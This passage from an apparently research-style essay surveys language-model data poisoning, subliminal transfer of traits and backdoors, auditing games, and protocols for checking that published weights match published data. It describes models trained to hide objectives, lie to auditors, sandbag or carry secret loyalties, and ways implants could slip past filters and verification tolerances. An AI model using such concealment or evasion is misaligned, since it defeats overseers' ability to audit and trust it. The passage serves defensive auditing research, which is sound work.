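In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and a clean one averaged 58.3 percent. The backdoor rarely activated right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the success rate of the folder-path trigger rose to 92 percent. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed the backdoor.

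The most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a technical fact, in the style of a changelog, manual page or forum answer, and never showed an agent being attacked. Imitation conversations, which would be easier to spot, reached only 3.2 percent with the folder-path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that the documents contain little that a filter could detect.

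The second part may be too pessimistic. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, about 500,000 documents all recommended the same download address. An auditor who counted the addresses inside commands might well notice it.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. At a rate of 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, and never without the trigger. That figure comes from a single training run with the punctuation trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, so the exact number means little. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but planting a specific action that has to survive later training seems to require more poison than planting gibberish.

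All of Hu and colleagues' models read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. If it depends on the share, an attacker needs more poisoned text as the corpus grows. For example, a tenth of a percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens. Poisoning that share may still be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training corpus.

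Attackers can also target the smaller datasets that developers use after the first stage of training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that a small number of poisoned examples can also plant backdoors in agents. It also considers attackers who tamper with the environment in which an agent collects its own training examples. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Poisoned checkpoints are a problem for anyone who relies on released data, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's checkpoint and publishes all of its own examples has released the data for only the last part of the training.

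### From clean labels to hidden traits

In the late 2010s, researchers developed a less conspicuous way to poison image classifiers, called clean-label poisoning. The attacker changes the pixels of the planted images enough to affect what the classifier learns, but too slightly for a person to notice. Every image keeps its correct label, so a reviewer who compares images with labels finds no mistakes. Souly and colleagues report that Bouaziz and colleagues later did something comparable with language models, optimizing training text so that a model learned a response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in the text.

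Both methods require the attacker to craft the examples. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that it generates about something else, and nobody has to design the signal. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025. Their basic experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) recount it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, went like this:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls.
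2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.

The student model often names the owl as its favorite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. The paraphrases that passed on a preference for dolphins came from a later version of the experiment.

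A toy experiment from the same work helps explain this. The teacher was a small network with one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. It learned to read digits in the usual way. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards it could read digits, even though it had never seen one during training.

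The shared starting weights explain why. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. On a given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher's weights, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and this guarantee no longer holds.

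### When traits pass from model to model

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on a shared base model. A preference passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open research model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more widely and found weak exceptions. They used small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 percent did, by a median of less than one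 point. Some transfer occurred even between different model families. In a larger test by Feng and colleagues, a Llama model trained on a million of Qwen's number lists named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student.

Researchers also disagree about which training settings matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect peaked at an intermediate adapter rank, which is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each table of weights, and disappeared when training could change every weight. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to the earlier study's use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the most restricted adapters transferred the trait best. With about 26,000 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent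 for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

The effect therefore also occurs with full fine-tuning, which needs far more data than LoRA to produce it. The result also complicates certifying a dataset as clean, because the same lists can be nearly harmless under one set of training choices and strongly bias the model under another.

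The LoRA study also found that its students showed the trait mainly when the hidden instructions that open a conversation matched those used in training. One student, trained on number lists under instructions that introduced it as ChatGPT, named the wolf 98 percent of the time under the same instructions but less than 1 percent of the time under Qwen's usual ones. The study treats this as evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. But a test under the wrong instructions can also miss the trait, much as a test without the trigger misses a backdoor.

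Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a teacher could also pass on a backdoor, which is a more complicated behavior than preferring an animal. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on about 90,000 of these lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 percent for their teachers. The students never answered in French when a prompt contained a man's name or no name, but they sometimes did for women's names that the teacher had not seen in training.

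The main experiment made the backdoor easier to transfer by training students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just the numbers it chose, and by keeping only the half of the lists that were most characteristic of the teacher. A student that saw only the chosen numbers needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17 percent before falling to 8.5 percent. Feng and colleagues repeated the easier version and could not transfer the backdoor by full fine-tuning at any learning rate they tried. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof, which seems right, because the results show that number lists can carry a backdoor but not that this is a practical way to attack a commercial model.

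### What filtering leaves behind

A filter that deletes every mention of owls removes nothing from these lists, because they never mention owls. The signal may still leave statistical traces. Tang and colleagues took lists from the original, unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. In small Pythia models, these artificial lists still transferred 40 to 92 percent as much of the preference as the teacher's own, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An auditor with clean lists from the same model could compare the frequencies, but would find nothing by reading the lists one at a time.

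A teacher model can pass on more hidden information through natural language than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 to love a person, country or religion and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They removed every answer that a list of telltale words or an AI judge connected to the favorite. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from a different model family, still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

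The researchers then tested 11 defenses on the data, including some stronger than any a real auditor could use. In one, they told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which favorite to look for, but it flagged less than 6 percent of the examples. After a control that deleted a tenth of the data at random, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favorite 80 percent of the time. With the judge's filtering, it did so 64 percent of the time, and when another model had paraphrased every answer, 60 percent. The same approach also planted a backdoor that made models more likely to praise Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned.

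Draganov and colleagues conclude that even someone who fully knows the method cannot filter out the poison. Later work suggests that a better judge would have caught more of it. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in 200 of the supposedly clean examples contained one. A newer AI judge, given the original instructions, rejected about half of the examples with these words but only 2 percent of the rest. In a single trial, student models trained on data that this judge had filtered named Catholicism about half as often.

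This attack also required far more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor. In most of the tests, the teacher had written the entire dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who slips a few hundred pages onto the web could therefore expect little from this attack, but it could be useful to a supplier who sells whole datasets or to whoever controls the model that writes them.

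Developers now routinely train models on other models' outputs, which can spread traits without an attacker. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, collected answers to 20,000 general prompts from a Qwen model that tends to deny facts censored by the Chinese government. A filter found only four examples on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them. A Llama model trained on the rest denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1 percent before training. Adding 660 honest answers on those topics lowered the rate to about 5 percent. Conmy knew which trait to correct, but developers wouldn't know which answers to add to counter an unknown backdoor.

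A model can pass on a preference through text it did not write. Feng and colleagues tested another method that drew its training data from an existing collection of paired answers, in which people had marked the better one. A model scored each pair by how much an instruction to love owls would strengthen its preference for the marked answer. A student trained only on the highest-scoring pairs could acquire the love of owls. Every example was genuine, so the bias came from the model's selection. To detect it, an auditor would need the full collection and the selection rule as well as the published examples.

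### The teacher as an unseen ancestor

Of these experiments, the French backdoor is the closest to Thompson's compiler. A developer who trains a model on clean-looking lists of numbers gets the teacher model's backdoor, much as Thompson's administrator got a doctored binary from clean source code. In both cases, the backdoor comes from an earlier program that the published material does not include.

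Thompson's source code was clean, and an unrelated compiler would have turned it into a clean program, whereas the number lists themselves carry the backdoor in a form that people cannot read. A university that retrained the student from the same lists and the same base model would reproduce the backdoor, and a correspondence check would pass. Training an unrelated base model on the lists would be closer to using a second compiler, since the trait mostly fails to transfer between model families. But phantom transfer does work across families, so that remedy would not work for every kind of generated text.

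Thompson's compiler also copied its rules perfectly in every generation because he had written a rule to do so. The French teacher had no such rule, and its students kept about a quarter of its success rate. If each later generation lost the same proportion, the rate would fall to about 6 percent in the next generation and below 2 percent in the one after. None of these experiments tracked a backdoor that far, and different training choices might preserve more of it. However, Thompson's attack needed an attacker who recognized the compiler's source in advance, but a model can pass on a trait through almost any text it writes, without anyone intending it.

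If another model wrote the training data, the same doubt therefore applies to that model, and to any model that wrote data for it in turn. The published text may not even contain what carries the trait. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own training text and the teacher contributed only its probabilities for each next token, yet the students still acquired the teacher's preferences. An auditor who received all the text from such a run would have only the student's own writing, and would need the teacher's weights to see the probabilities it learned from.

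## Experiments in which auditors can search the training data

Researchers have measured how much a dataset helps auditors look for hidden behavior. Premise 4 of the argument for release depends on this. Most of these tests used fine-tuning datasets small enough for an AI auditor to read in full. The text used in the first stage of training a large language model is much longer, so what an auditor can find there depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects.

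### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a secret objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning so that people don't have to. The model's secret aim was to write whatever it believed reward models liked, even when this made the answer worse. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated in simplified form on an open Llama model:

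1. The trainers had the model read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. They trained the model to act on most of these biases but held five back. The Llama model acted on those five as well, though it had only read about them.
3. They trained the model not to admit any of this under questioning. One of the invented biases gave it a motive, because reward models supposedly gave terrible scores to answers that acknowledged such flaws.

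The auditors faced a problem similar to finding a backdoor, because the model did odd things in scattered situations and denied having a reason. The behavior is not quite a backdoor, since no single trigger sets it off.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not. Marks and colleagues credit a mix of techniques, including inspecting the model's internal activity, trying prompts meant to expose the objective, and analyzing the training data. The result doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because the team that failed had neither.

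A later experiment gives a partial answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game. They could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity, and search the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42 percent of the time. Anthropic found that the internal inspection and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, the inspection suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. The success rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

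The data in this game were also unusually helpful to auditors, because the invented documents described the biases in plain English. A team that searched for "reward model" would have found an explanation of the whole scheme, which someone planting a backdoor has no reason to include.

Models that learn a behavior from such documents also seem easier to audit without the data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to conceal 14 behaviors, using documents that described the behavior for some models and sample conversations that showed it for others. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the behavior 51 percent of the time in the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22 percent of the time in the hardest, which had learned from conversations.

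### Audits that vary what the auditor can see

A more direct comparison comes from companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A malicious customer can use this service to strip out a model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor 13 fine-tuned models, eight from known attacks and five harmless. The attackers' datasets had all passed a standard content filter. The auditor rated each model's risk from 0 to 10, and Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of every model for each set of tools:

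| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the model | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard list of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and training examples | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 0.833 |
| Questions, training examples, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
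| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The training examples alone were more useful than either way of testing the model alone. The percentages in the middle column are imprecise because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate amounts to one audit. AUROC is steadier because it uses all the scores. By that measure, an auditor with only the training examples did nearly as well as one with the best combination of tools.

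The transcripts show why the data helped. In one attack, the customer wrote all the harmful examples in a cipher, so the fine-tuned model refused harmful requests in English but answered those in the cipher. The auditor read three examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The fine-tuned model answered in cipher, while the original model gave a confused reply. In another case, the auditor found a backdoor's trigger in the dataset and tried it on the model.

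When only 1 percent of the dataset was harmful, the auditor could not catch the attack by looking at a few examples. It caught the attack after other models had summarized the entire dataset piece by piece. It did worst on lists of numbers generated by a misbehaving teacher model, which contain nothing suspicious for a reader to notice.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compared questioning a model with screening its training data. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would favor one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations. None of the five questioning methods exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17 percent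 of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random, and had a small AI model rate how worrying each was. When 12.5 percent of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125 percent, one of the three top-rated conversations was. A single poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation, and would also reveal the politician's name, which the questioners had lacked.

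But a sample of 100 conversations works only when the poison is common. When 3.125 percent of the data is poisoned, the sample contains about three poisoned conversations on average. These conversations also openly encouraged violence, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could craft data to evade this kind of screening. Their auditors never had the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching the data would work better than inspecting the model's internals.

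AuditBench could be used to test that, since its training data is public, but none of the 13 sets of tools in the original study included a way to search it. Anyone who runs the test should first check that the models misbehave. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models and kept seven. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

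Two other audits without training data had opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors had the weights but did not know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80, during which they could train the models further, they had classified two correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that an auditor at Anthropic needed less than two hours to distinguish three saboteurs from two harmless models, mostly by reading test conversations. Nobody had trained those saboteurs to hide their behavior. Training data probably matter most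 when a model conceals its behavior, although these two audits differed in too many ways to prove it.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Lamerton and Roger's original training set had about 60,000 conversations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its open model OLMo 2 32B on 3.16 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and published the documents. At 10 cents per million tokens, having an AI model read everything once would cost about $460,000. That is affordable for a government institute but not for a Debian volunteer, so most auditors need a way to find the relevant documents without reading the rest.

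**Exact text search** is the fastest method. Ai2's index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. A search finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion positions. The auditor must already know some of the wording, such as a web address or a suspected trigger.

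**Output tracing** requires a suspicious output, but the auditor doesn't need to know which words in it matter. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces outputs using the same index. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those with the least common wording, and lists up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

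OLMoTrace depends on exact wording, so small changes can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many unrelated documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

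**Influence estimates** try to measure how much training on each example contributed to a suspicious output y. A training step on an example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L is the model's prediction error, ∇L(z) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. The step changes the error on y by about −η∇L(y)·∇L(z). If the dot product is positive, training on z made y more likely, even if the two share no words. An auditor can rank the training examples by their dot products.

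This method also starts from a known bad output, and it requires the weights as well as the data. It takes a lot of computation because the auditor needs a gradient, with one entry per weight, for every training example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that each example's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that it is hard to separate from noise, and proposes using the model's internal activations instead. Liu and colleagues consider the classical version of the method unworkable for trillions of tokens.

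Retraining without the suspected examples is the reliable way to confirm such an estimate. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) did this with a small model that had learned, partly through reinforcement learning, to answer a nonsense word with a nonsense code. Removing the responsible examples lowered the rate of the response by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other examples changed nothing. The researchers already knew which examples were responsible because they had planted the behavior. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts at a task, so outsiders could trace a behavior to them only if the developer published those attempts too.

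**Filters for unusual clusters** require the least from the auditor. They turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content, then group similar documents and flag groups that look out of place. With ordinary embeddings, the auditor has little control over which properties determine the grouping. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses embeddings in which each number stands for a recognizable concept, and looks for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. A backdoor's training examples contain such a pairing. The auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular pairing, but does have to decide which of the many odd pairings in a web-sized corpus are malicious.

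### Two auditors and 250 harmful documents

In the poisoning experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models write gibberish. Suppose someone planted that many among OLMo's 3.16 billion documents, each pairing an odd phrase with advice to call a fraudster's telephone number about a tax refund.

The first auditor has a user's complaint that the model said to call that number. Like the investigator with the server's address, she knows what to search for, so she finds all 250 documents within seconds and sees the odd phrase they share.

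Her search is this easy because a telephone number has to appear exactly. If the backdoor made the model praise one brand of tax software in different words each time, she could search for the brand, but she would also get every honest review. If the backdoor made the model produce gibberish, searching for that output would probably find nothing useful. It would be better to search for phrases from the user's prompt, because one of them would be the trigger.

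The second auditor has no complaint and no suspicion. He can draw documents at random and read them. Each planted document has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out of a sample of n documents from a corpus of N, so the sample misses all 250 with a probability of about (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 0.0119 × 3.164 billion ≈ 37.7 million documents.

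At one document a minute and 2,000 hours a year, he would need about 314 years to read the sample. An AI model could read it for about $5,500 at 10 cents per million tokens. But the sample would contain only about three planted documents on average, and the model would have to recognize one without knowing what was wrong with it.

An AI model that reads the entire corpus will see all 250 planted documents, but false alarms become the main problem. Even if it caught every planted document and wrongly flagged only one harmless document in a thousand, it would produce about 3.2 million false alarms, more than 12,000 for each real find. A second, stricter reading could remove many of them if the planted documents looked more suspicious than the harmless ones, as pages of gibberish would, though a page with a telephone number and some tax advice might not.

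The second auditor's best chance may be to find a clue outside the training data. For example, a scan of the weights might reveal part of the odd phrase, and he could then search the data for it as the first auditor did.

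## Checking that published weights came from the published data

Searching the published data won't reveal a backdoor that someone added after training, like the one at the first invented company. An outsider can't reliably detect it by repeating the training and comparing the weights, as reproducible builds allow for binaries, because two honest training runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

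### Why honest runs diverge

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most training split long sums among thousands of small units, and different GPUs combine the partial sums in different orders.

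*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each generate different random numbers from the same seed. Standard software may also feed in the documents in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

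Tiny differences between training runs can grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models.

An auditor who retrains a model with unrelated software will get different weights and won't know whether rounding or an implant caused the difference. Diverse double-compiling can't solve this, because it requires the compiled program to be a compiler that can be used again. A language model produces text, not another set of weights, so there is no second round in which the differences would disappear.

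### Exactly repeatable training

Developers can make training repeatable on their own machines by always adding numbers in the same order. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, though it can slow one of the main calculations in training by up to 37.9 percent. The training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese open-weight model, is deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and calls exact repetition "a *tractable engineering problem*". *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses how to keep reinforcement learning identical when the work is divided among GPUs differently.

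An outsider usually has different hardware, which makes it harder to repeat the training exactly. RepDL, a software library, fixes the rounding and the order of operations so that different machines get identical results. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses the same problem for training with four-bit numbers.

The most complete demonstration is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that performs every operation in the same order on all supported hardware. Where chips behave differently, RepOps matches the least capable one. For example, it makes Nvidia GPUs treat tiny numbers as zero because some other chips do. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same one. Training also uses the documents in the same order,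 however many GPUs take part.

Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state at every step. To audit a step, an outsider loads a checkpoint and replays the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another, on a single machine. That machine can be an Apple computer or one with an ordinary processor. If the resulting hash matches the published one, the published data and code produced that step.

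This precision made training about five times slower than with well-optimized standard software. Calculating the hashes took another 21 percent of the running time. Partly because of the extra computation, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for the Ai2 model.

Auditing is slow as well. One of Gensyn's own GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Its engineers had to restart the run several times and found that the repeated steps gave the same hashes, but this was the developer checking its own work.

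Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary. If the library contained an implant, every auditor who used it would reproduce the implant and get matching hashes, as happened with the doctored `strip` on NixOS. But because each operation has only one correct answer, down to the last bit, someone could write an independent library that follows the same rules and compare the results exactly. This would restore much of the protection that diverse double-compiling offers.

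### A protocol for ordinary training

Most developers don't train this way, so a checker has to allow for some honest difference. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a protocol for doing so without repeating the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, combines the hashes with a freely chosen 32-bit number, and hashes the result to get the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents.
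2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training record consists of these checkpoints, the data, the code and the settings. The developer can commit to the data and checkpoints by handing over their hashes, which would expose any later substitution.
3. The checker recomputes the seed and confirms that it gives the reported starting weights and document order.
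4. The checker runs cheap tests on every segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints. One measures how far the weights moved, and another looks for signs that the model had just read the data listed for that segment.
5. The checker reruns any suspicious segments, along with some others if the budget allows, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

Without the first step, a dishonest developer could claim that the "random" starting weights were almost the same as the final ones. The developer could also write documents designed to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular point in training. When the seed depends on the data, changing one character in a document changes the order of the whole dataset, so the developer can't plan what the weights will be when the model reaches a given document.

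The test in step 4 relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, then gradually loses that advantage. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization = (average prediction error on held-out documents) − (prediction error on d).

If the training record is genuine, this value is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. The checker can test 1 percent of the documents in each segment. This test and the checks on the seed together take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

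The same measurement can show whether the developer skipped some of the data. The checker measures how much memorization of each document rose during the segment, then sets a threshold that 10 percent of held-out documents fall below. Suppose that 1 percent of documents from an honest segment also fall below it. If the developer skipped half the segment, about 5.5 percent of the segment's documents would fall below the threshold, because the skipped half would look like held-out text. Dividing 5.5 percent by 10 percent gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the fraction skipped.

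For a rerun, let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ the reported checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ₁ the checker's own result. Writing ‖·‖ for the distance between two sets of weights, the error is

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

The checker compares the disagreement with how far the weights moved during the segment. It accepts the segment if the disagreement, relative to that movement, is below a tolerance chosen to allow for differences that can arise in honest training.

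Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They tried four ways of cheating:

| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of earlier data |
| Hides the jump by inserting averages of the checkpoints on either side | The averaged checkpoints have not memorized the data listed for them |
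| Skips some of the listed data | The skipped documents look like held-out ones |
| Trains on additional, unlisted data | A rerun gives different weights, and an unusually large movement may show which segment to rerun |

The last kind of cheating, training on undisclosed extra documents, matters most for backdoors. The memorization test can't catch it because the checker doesn't have those documents. Reruns exposed it when the researchers added 50 percent more of the same kind of text to a segment, or 5 percent of computer code. However, they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would go unnoticed, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

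The additions in their experiments were large compared with what a backdoor needs. Each segment of the GPT-2 run had about 490 million tokens, so a developer who put all 250 of Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents (about 420,000 tokens) into one segment would increase its size by less than 0.1 percent.

### Segments that nobody reruns

A checker can also miss an altered segment by not rerunning it. If a developer altered one of 1,000 segments and the checker reruns 50 at random, the checker has a 5 percent chance of catching the alteration. For a 95 percent chance, the checker would have to rerun 950 segments. These figures assume that rerunning the altered segment always exposes the alteration, so the real chance could be lower.

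Adding checkers helps more if they coordinate. If each reran 50 segments chosen independently at random, it would take 59 checkers to have a 95 percent chance of rerunning any given segment, and together they would do almost three times as much work as the original training. Twenty checkers could cover all 1,000 segments by dividing them up and rerunning 50 each.

A checker can also choose which segments to rerun based on where tampering is most likely. The invented employee altered the weights after training had finished, so the last segment would be the obvious one to rerun first. An attacker could make the change earlier, but later training on clean data may weaken it, as it weakened the backdoor that switched models to German. Late segments may therefore be more worth rerunning than early ones, although Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor survived another full stage of clean training.

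### What fits inside the tolerance

Even a checker who reruns the right segment may accept it if the implant is small. The error formula combines all the weights into a single distance, which can hide a change to a few of them. Take a model with a billion weights and suppose that each moves by about the same amount during a segment. An attacker changes ten neurons with 4,000 weights each, moving every one of those weights by that same amount. The added distance, as a share of the distance the whole model traveled, is

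√(40,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If the tolerance were 1 percent, the change could pass, and the attacker could repeat it in each of the next 20 segments. Each rerun starts from the previous reported checkpoint, which already contains the earlier changes, so the checker would see only one small change at a time. Over those 20 segments, the ten neurons could move 20 times as far as in one segment.

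That doesn't prove such a change would be enough to implant a useful backdoor. But Zeng and colleagues made backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, and Choi and colleagues list small weight changes among the attacks they cannot detect. Comparing neurons separately would make this alteration much easier to see, but to set the tolerance, a checker would need to know how much individual neurons normally differ between honest reruns.

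If training can be repeated exactly, the check can use zero tolerance, so small changes to the weights can't go unnoticed. If the developer commits to a hash of the weights at every step, changing one bit of one weight makes a replay fail.

### Checking each step during training

A checker who works alongside the developer can find a problem before the rest of the run depends on it. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps for settings such as a supervisor checking an employee's work. After each step, the checker starts from the same weights, repeats the step using the declared data, and compares the results. To save time, the checker updates only the last layer or last few layers. The allowed difference between results is based on how much repeated honest runs differ from one another.

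Checking a training step this way is about three times faster than performing it. In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, the method reliably detected attacks that poisoned at least 10 percent of a batch, the set of examples used in one step. Seddik and colleagues chose this level because they considered it about the minimum for a stealthy attack. At that level, a trigger made a small Llama model refuse harmless requests 56 percent of the time, but the smallest Qwen model only 16 percent of the time.

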